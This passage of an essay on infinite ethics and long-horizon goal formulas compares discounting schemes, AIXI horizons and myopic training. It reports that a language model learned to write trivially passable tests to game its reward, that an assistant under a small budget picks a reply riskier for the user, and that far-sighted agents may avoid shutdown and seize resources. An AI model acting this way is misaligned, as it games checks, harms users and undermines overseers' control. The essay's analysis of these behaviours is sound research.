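A low probability threshold also fails to exclude the endless futures that matter most here. Few cosmologists would say that dark energy has less than a one-in-a-million chance of fading, although fading dark energy alone would not be enough for life to continue forever.

### Accepting the gamble

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that we should accept the reckless answer. In an example called Dyson's Wager, you can spend $2,000 on mosquito nets that will certainly save one life, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter made of electrons paired with positrons. Funding the research has a tiny chance of bringing about infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks the research is better even if this chance is one in 10^100, but admits that this answer feels wrong.

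Wilkinson replies that people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results give us good reason to distrust a feeling of absurdity about tiny chances, but they do not show that the gamble is wise.

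Wilkinson's stronger argument is that the alternatives are worse. Theories that reject the gamble can make today's choices depend on events in ancient Egypt that those choices can't affect. A limit on total utility has this effect when the total includes everyone who has ever lived. Some of these theories also fail to rank options the way we already know we would rank them if we learned more.

Recklessness also has serious drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas prove that it leads to infinity obsession under very weak assumptions, and that it allows St Petersburg-like gambles even if we do not calculate expected values. They imagine descendants who must divide their resources between building a utopia and looking for a way to achieve infinite value, which they are almost sure is impossible. Reckless descendants would probably devote nearly everything to the search, and would continue until they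 were certain it was hopeless.

The conflict may be smaller for people alive now, because any civilisation that hopes to achieve something infinite must first survive and learn a great deal, which it should also do if only finite value is possible. A and B could therefore require much the same actions for centuries. The reasons for acting would still be strange. For example, the main reason to avoid smoking would be to live long enough for someone to discover how to give you infinite value, and avoiding lung cancer for its own sake would matter much less.

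Choosing a timid theory may not avoid these problems. Suppose you give some credence to a theory with bounded utility u₁ and some to total utilitarianism, whose utility u₂ has no limit. If you treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, your combined utility is

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂

where both weights are above zero. However small α₂ is, u has no upper limit, so you are reckless. You could avoid this by following only the theory you think most likely, or by letting theories bargain like parties in a parliament so that none can take over the decision. Sandberg and Manheim mention the parliament as a simple way to keep infinities from deciding everything.

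### Comparing life-years across cosmologies

Combining several cosmologies also requires a common unit of value. If the totals are finite, that unit can be a year of good life. Such a year is the same whether or not the universe later recollapses, so 10^50 life-years in one future and 10^58 in another can be compared directly. Moral theories are harder to combine because they may not share a unit.

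When totals are infinite, different cosmologies may not share a common unit of value. Overtaking ranks two policies by which is ahead in the long run, but it doesn't determine how to weigh that lead against a loss of 10^57 life-years in a finite universe. Subtracting outcomes place by place preserves the unit if the differences add up to the same finite total in any order. An agent that cared about the percentage of life-years that are good in an eternally inflating universe would have to decide how many life-years in a finite universe a percentage point was worth, and physics doesn't determine this.

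A finite total is also the same whether we add it up by person or by date, but an infinite one may not be. *On infinite ethics* describes an endless line of immortal people who all start happy. Each day, the next person in line becomes permanently sad. On every date, infinitely many people are happy and only finitely many are sad. Yet every person is happy for finitely many days and sad for infinitely many. Someone who gives this future any credence has to choose whether to count by person or by date, a choice that makes no difference in finite futures.

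One possible convention rescales values so that the best available policy scores 1 in every cosmology and the worst scores 0. In the example with three futures, A scores 1 and B scores 0 in both finite futures, and the scores are reversed in the endless one. The civilisation should then choose B only if its credence in endless computation is above 50%, so a tiny credence no longer determines the choice.

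But suppose it also considers policy C, which produces no good life-years. C scores 0 in every future, and B's score in the finite futures rises to 0.9. A still scores 0 in the endless future, because 10^58 is a zero fraction of infinity. B is now better if the probability of endless computation is above 1/11, or about 9%. At a 20% credence in endless computation, adding C changes the best choice from A to B, even though nobody would choose C.

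## Ways of specifying long-term goals compared

Rescaling values doesn't change the running example's basic formula, which causes many of the example's problems. A civilisation that cares about good life-years could also add them up differently, or not add them up at all. In the table, v_t is the number of good life-years lived in year t. "Nearly" means that no policy is best, but policies can come as close to the ceiling as you like.

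| Specification | Formula | Defined? | Comparable? | Attained? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted total | Σ v_t over all years | Yes, if infinity counts as a value | Infinite totals all tie | No | No |
| Exponential discounting | Σ γ^t v_t, with γ below 1 | Yes | After someone chooses γ | Yes, if the sum is finite | Mostly |
| Fixed end date | Σ v_t up to year T | Yes | After someone chooses T | Yes | Yes, if T is soon |
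| Long-run average | Limit of (v_1 + … + v_T)/T | Not always | Most policies tie | Nearly | No |
| Overtaking | A beats B if A's running total eventually stays ahead | Gives rankings, not values | Leaves gaps | No | Only for finite effects |
| Bounded utility | N/(N + K), where N is the total | Yes | After someone chooses K | Nearly | Mostly |
| Causal patch | Σ v over events that could send a signal home | Yes | After someone chooses "home" | Nearly, if the sum is finite | No |

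### The worker who never rests

The theory of artificial agents has the same problem with undiscounted totals. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the model's only significant arbitrary choice as the horizon, which is how far ahead the agent adds up rewards.

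Finding the best plan for a long lifetime and then letting the lifetime grow without limit doesn't always avoid the choice, because the limiting plan can be worthless. In Hutter's counterexample, a worker can take n² days of holiday after n days of unbroken work, and only the holidays have value. A worker with 110 days to live should work for 10 days and rest for 100. One with 10,100 days should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. The holiday starts later as the lifetime grows, so an immortal worker following this rule would never take one.

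The worker could do much better by working one day and resting one, then working two and resting four, then working three and resting nine, and so on. After a hundred rounds, 98.5% of the days have been holidays. So the limit of the best finite plans is the worst infinite plan. Hutter was unsure whether the horizon matters much once it is large enough, and gave 2^(2^16) steps (about 10^19,728) as an example.

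### Discounting and the people it discounts

If output grows at a rate g and the discount rate is r, the discounted total is proportional to

∫ e^((g − r)t) dt

If output grows at rate g and is discounted at rate r, its total discounted value is 1/(r − g) times the present year's output when g is less than r, and infinite otherwise. When g is just below r, a small error in either rate changes the total greatly. At a discount rate of 1%, growth of 0.9% forever makes the total 1,000 times the present year's output, and growth of 0.99% makes it 10,000 times. Since limits on reachable matter rule out endless exponential growth, any positive discount rate makes the total finite.

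*Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) proves a bound on how much a discounting agent can lose by planning only T steps ahead. If the agent can lose at most L in any one step, and each step counts δ times as much as the one before, the total loss is at most Lδ^T/(1 − δ). With ten billion good life-years at stake each year and a 1% annual discount, everything after the next 3,000 years is worth at most 0.08 of a life-year, or about a month of one person's life.

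The moral objection to discounting is that it gives people's lives less weight the later they occur. At 1% a year, saving one person in 2100 is worth more than saving 150 people with equally good lives in 2600. But living in 2600 doesn't make a person's life less good or their death less bad. Tarsney and Wilkinson define impartiality as giving every life the same weight wherever and whenever it occurs. By this definition, discounting for time alone is not impartial.

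A common defence is that the discount stands for the risk of not surviving. This works for an agent that cares only about its own rewards, because they stop when it dies. But other people can live on after the agent dies, so an agent maximising good life-years should discount only for risks to those lives. Vacuum decay is such a risk, but it is far too unlikely to justify a discount of 1% a year.

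Discount weights can also fall much more slowly. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) requires the weights to have a finite sum and never increase, but they need not shrink exponentially. For example, year k can have a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). At the start of year k, half of the remaining weight then lies in the next k years, so the agent looks further ahead as it ages.

This makes the choice of year 1 matter a lot. If we count from the Big Bang, the year a thousand years from now has only about one seven-millionth less weight than this year, and a steady output forever is worth 13.8 billion times this year's output. If we count from this year, half of all the weight falls on the first twelve months. The gentler discount also gives an infinite total if yearly output grows in proportion to time, which might be possible without an event horizon.

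*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* favors a discount that reaches even further into the future. It gives year k a weight of 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest computer program that prints k. This would be a bizarre rule for valuing people. Those living in the year 10^100 would count for vastly more than those living in almost any year near it, because a much shorter program can print 10^100.

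### What happens near a deadline

A goal with a fixed end date gives full weight to every year before that date and none to later years. Suppose the date is the start of 3000, and in 2990 a civilisation must choose between two energy systems. One supports 11 billion good life-years a year for ten years and then kills everyone. The other supports 10 billion a year for a million years. By the deadline, the deadly system has produced 110 billion good life-years and the safe one 100 billion, so the goal favours the deadly one.

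Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, found a related effect. Each agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and it must stop if the budget reaches zero. In one example, the budget is a user's patience with an AI assistant. The user has 10 points of patience left, and the assistant has one reply to give.

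| Reply | Possible effects | True expected reward | Expected reward to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant can lose only the 10 points that remain, so it chooses the extreme answer even though the moderate one is better for the user. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that agents with small budgets behave this way near the end of their horizon. When the horizon is long and the budget small, agents tend to play safe, because surviving lets them collect later rewards. Evaluating the universe only up to a fixed date would encourage recklessness in the same way, because harm after that date would not count against the agent.

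A later deadline postpones this behaviour but makes the goal less stable. Most cosmology is irrelevant to a deadline a thousand years away, but if the deadline is 30 billion years away, it matters again whether the universe will collapse first.

### Deadlines that keep moving

An agent could instead always look the same distance ahead. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which an agent can collect a single reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. An agent that looks two steps ahead prefers to wait for 2/3. One step later it can have 2/3 at once or 3/4 after another wait, so it waits again, and it keeps waiting forever without collecting anything. An agent that discounts each step by 10% values the first four rewards at 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583, and later ones at even less, so it waits two steps and takes 3/4.

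Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent never changes its plans for this kind of reason if and only if the weights it uses later are the original weights multiplied by a constant. Any fixed schedule of weights for calendar years meets this condition, including one with a fixed end date. If the weights depend only on how far in the future a reward is, exponential discounting is the only consistent choice. They also prove that weights that almost meet the condition cause only small losses, so rounding errors in a discount rate do little harm.

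Endless postponement also happens in practice. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that planned simulated robots' movements five blocks at a time. The original objective rewarded being at the goal at the end of the plan. But the controller made a new plan after each block, which reset the deadline, so it could keep approaching the goal without arriving. Even when the goal was one block away, its plans came closest to the goal at the fifth block. Bansal and colleagues fixed this by training the controller to reach the goal as early as the example data showed it could, and then stay there. The new controller succeeded in an average of 94.5% of trials on a task of pushing a T-shaped object while replanning after every block.

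*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) extends a method of training agents by trial and error to discount functions of any shape. It reports that the time-consistent version learned faster and received more reward than an inconsistent one.

### Averages ignore every finite loss

Suppose one policy gives steady flourishing forever, and another lets everyone die, leaves the universe empty for a trillion years and then restores the same flourishing. Both have the same long-run average, because a finite number of bad years doesn't change an average over infinite time. The two-state model of recurrence had the same defect.

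Sometimes the long-run average doesn't exist. If good and empty eras alternate and each lasts twice as long as the one before, the share of good years keeps moving between one third and two thirds. Hutter shows that discounting from a later and later starting date can still give this history a definite value, provided that the agent's horizon lengthens fast enough as it ages. Like the average, this value ignores finite losses, because it doesn't depend on what happens in any finite period. Hutter also proves that the two values are equal whenever both exist.

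The average is even less suitable for a cooling universe. On Freeman Dyson's hibernation schedule, life continues forever, but total experience grows only as the fourth root of time, so experience per year falls towards zero. The long-run average is therefore zero, the same as if everyone died tomorrow.

### Overtaking, limits on utility and the causal patch

Overtaking, which compares running totals, avoids these ties. The second policy's total stays permanently behind by the amount it lost during the trillion empty years. But overtaking doesn't guarantee a best policy. In the example of rewards that rise from 1/2 towards 1, collecting the reward on any date is worse than collecting it on the next, and never collecting it is worse than collecting it on any date.

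A bounded utility function makes some of these failures harmless. With utility N/(N + K), the fund that doubles every century soon gets so close to the limit that waiting longer gains almost nothing. But there may still be no best policy, as Wyeth and Hutter show with nearly the same example, in which rewards keep rising yet all stay below 1. Their guarantee of a best policy requires continuity as well as a bound, and N/(N + K) lacks continuity for the same reason as the undiscounted total.

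An agent could also count only its own causal patch, the events from which a signal could ever reach its home. This usually gives a finite sum if dark energy is a cosmological constant, but it excludes many of the people the agent can affect. Settlers outside the Local Group would stop counting once expansion carried them beyond the horizon, even though their lives would go on as before. If they lived around one of the smallest stars, they would stop counting within the first 1.5% of the star's life.

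When an action's effects are finite, subtracting outcomes place by place is better than using the causal patch, because it includes settlers beyond the horizon. The causal patch is useful mainly when effects might spread without limit, for example when an agent could start a new inflating region.

### Agents that look only a short way ahead

Some AI researchers shorten an agent's horizon to make it safer. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents to consider only the reward for their next action, which is the same as setting γ to zero. An overseer supplies the foresight by adding a reward for actions that seem likely to be useful later.

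In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass, because easy tests raised the reward for the second step. Trained with the one-step method, it wrote better tests and programs. But an agent trained this way won't learn excellent long-term strategies that its overseer can't recognise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a naive version might be unable to plan for the long term at all. Applied to the cosmic future, the method would also shift the problem to the overseer, who would need some way to judge what is useful over billions of years.

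Another approach deliberately leaves some outcomes unranked. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in simple grid worlds to have preferences only between histories of the same length. The aim is for an agent to try to do well however long it runs, but have no reason to resist being switched off. This is sensible for a machine's own running time, but it would be a terrible goal for a civilisation because it would give no reason to prefer a long future to early extinction.

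Short horizons also make agents easier to check. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no overseer with finite powers can certify an agent as safe forever in every environment, but an overseer can efficiently check its safety over a finite number of steps.

### Choosing the goal later

Nobody has to choose a formula for the whole cosmic future today. In *On infinite ethics*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith guesses that the best response to the problems of infinite value is to help civilisation become wise and technologically mature, because it would then understand these questions better and be more able to act on the answers. William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe from catastrophe and then take as long as it needed to work out what to aim for, avoiding irreversible choices in the meantime.

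How long should the reflection last? Suppose a civilisation that chose its goal today would have a 50% chance of choosing well, and that the chance of a mistake falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every thousand years. If it also loses a fraction h of its prospects each year, through catastrophes or galaxies drifting out of reach, its chance of success after t years of reflection is

e^(−ht) × (1 − ½e^(−t/1000))

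| Yearly loss, h | Best length of reflection | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,700 years | 77% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3,900 years | 95% |
| 1 in 5 billion (receding galaxies only) | 14,700 years | Over 99.99% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that this choice can be much more stable than the others. A civilisation that planned for the last row when the third was true would reflect for almost 11,000 years too long, but its chance of success would fall only from 95% to 86%. There is also a best length of reflection whenever h is above zero. If h were zero, so that waiting had no downside, another century of reflection would always be better, like another century in the doubling fund.

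The weakest assumption is that more reflection leads to fewer mistakes. A civilisation could grow more confident in a bad idea, or a small group could take control and end the debate. Someone would also have to recognise when the civilisation was wise enough to stop reflecting. Still, people can make progress on preventing wars, keeping institutions open to criticism and learning more physics without first agreeing on how to compare infinite totals.

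### Are open options a well-posed goal?

This advice is hard to turn into a goal such as "keep as many options open as possible", because the number of options depends on how finely we describe them. A council that can build a clinic in a hundred colours doesn't have a hundred times as many worthwhile choices. Tegmark lists one measure of open options, causal entropy, among the quantities that physics may be able to define, but it has the same problem.

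The goal of keeping options open also needs a date. Suppose a civilisation can leave its energy in a store that leaks 1% every century, or use half of it to build a vault that never leaks. The leaky store holds more for about the first 6,900 years, and the vault holds more after that. To know which keeps more options open, the civilisation must decide when it will want to use them, which is the kind of choice it was trying to avoid. If the universe cools forever and the store never leaks, the same energy can do more every century, so the civilisation would keep its options open by never using the energy.

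Waiting can eliminate options. Galaxies keep passing out of reach, so anyone who wants to keep the option of settling them has to send ships, which uses energy and may be impossible to undo.

It also matters whose options we count. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines an argument by Turner and colleagues that agents maximising a long-run average tend to avoid shutdown, because a shut-down agent can never reach any other state. They also conjecture that agents that barely discount the future would tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense. If so, an agent could preserve its own options by reducing other people's, but the paper notes that Turner and colleagues offer no extended argument for the conjecture.

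In a better version, the value of an option depends on what people might learn. Suppose two candidate goals each have a 50% chance of being right. Policy A is worth 100 if the first is right and nothing if the second is, and policy B is the reverse. Choosing now has an expected value of 50. Waiting to find out which goal is right and then choosing is worth 100 minus whatever value is lost through the delay, so waiting is better if that loss is less than 50.

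This version is well posed if the list of goals is finite, their values share a scale, the loss from delay is known, and the agent has a chance to learn before doing anything irreversible. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes an agent whose first action sends it permanently to heaven or hell. The agent has no clue which action leads where. No policy does well in both possible worlds, and no available action keeps the agent's options open.

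### Five possible futures

The final table applies each specification to good life-years in five futures. In the first four, we count only lives within reach, and in the last, we count the whole multiverse unless the specification excludes most of it. "Works" means the specification gives a useful ranking once someone has chosen its rate, date or limit.

| Specification | Recollapse | Constant dark energy, vacuum decays | Constant dark energy, no decay | Endless cooling | Eternal inflation |
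|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted total | Finite, but sensitive to the date of the crunch | Finite, but of unknown size | Finite unless life recurs | Infinite under many policies | Infinite under every policy |
| Exponential discounting | Works | Works | Works | Works | Infinite if volume outgrows the discount |
| Fixed end date | Works if the date is before the crunch | Works | Works | Works | Depends on the choice of clock |
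| Long-run average | Same ranking as the total | Zero under every policy | Zero, or the same under every policy if life recurs | Zero even if life never ends | Physics fixes it |
| Overtaking | Same ranking as the total | Same ranking as the total | Same ranking as the total; still works for finite effects if life recurs | Ranks many policies, but none is best | Works for finite effects |
| Bounded utility | Works | Works | Works unless life recurs | Infinite totals all tie | All policies tie |
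| Causal patch | Finite, but excludes late and distant lives | Finite, but excludes settlers beyond the horizon | The same, but infinite if life recurs | Infinite under many policies | One civilisation can matter, if the patch is finite |
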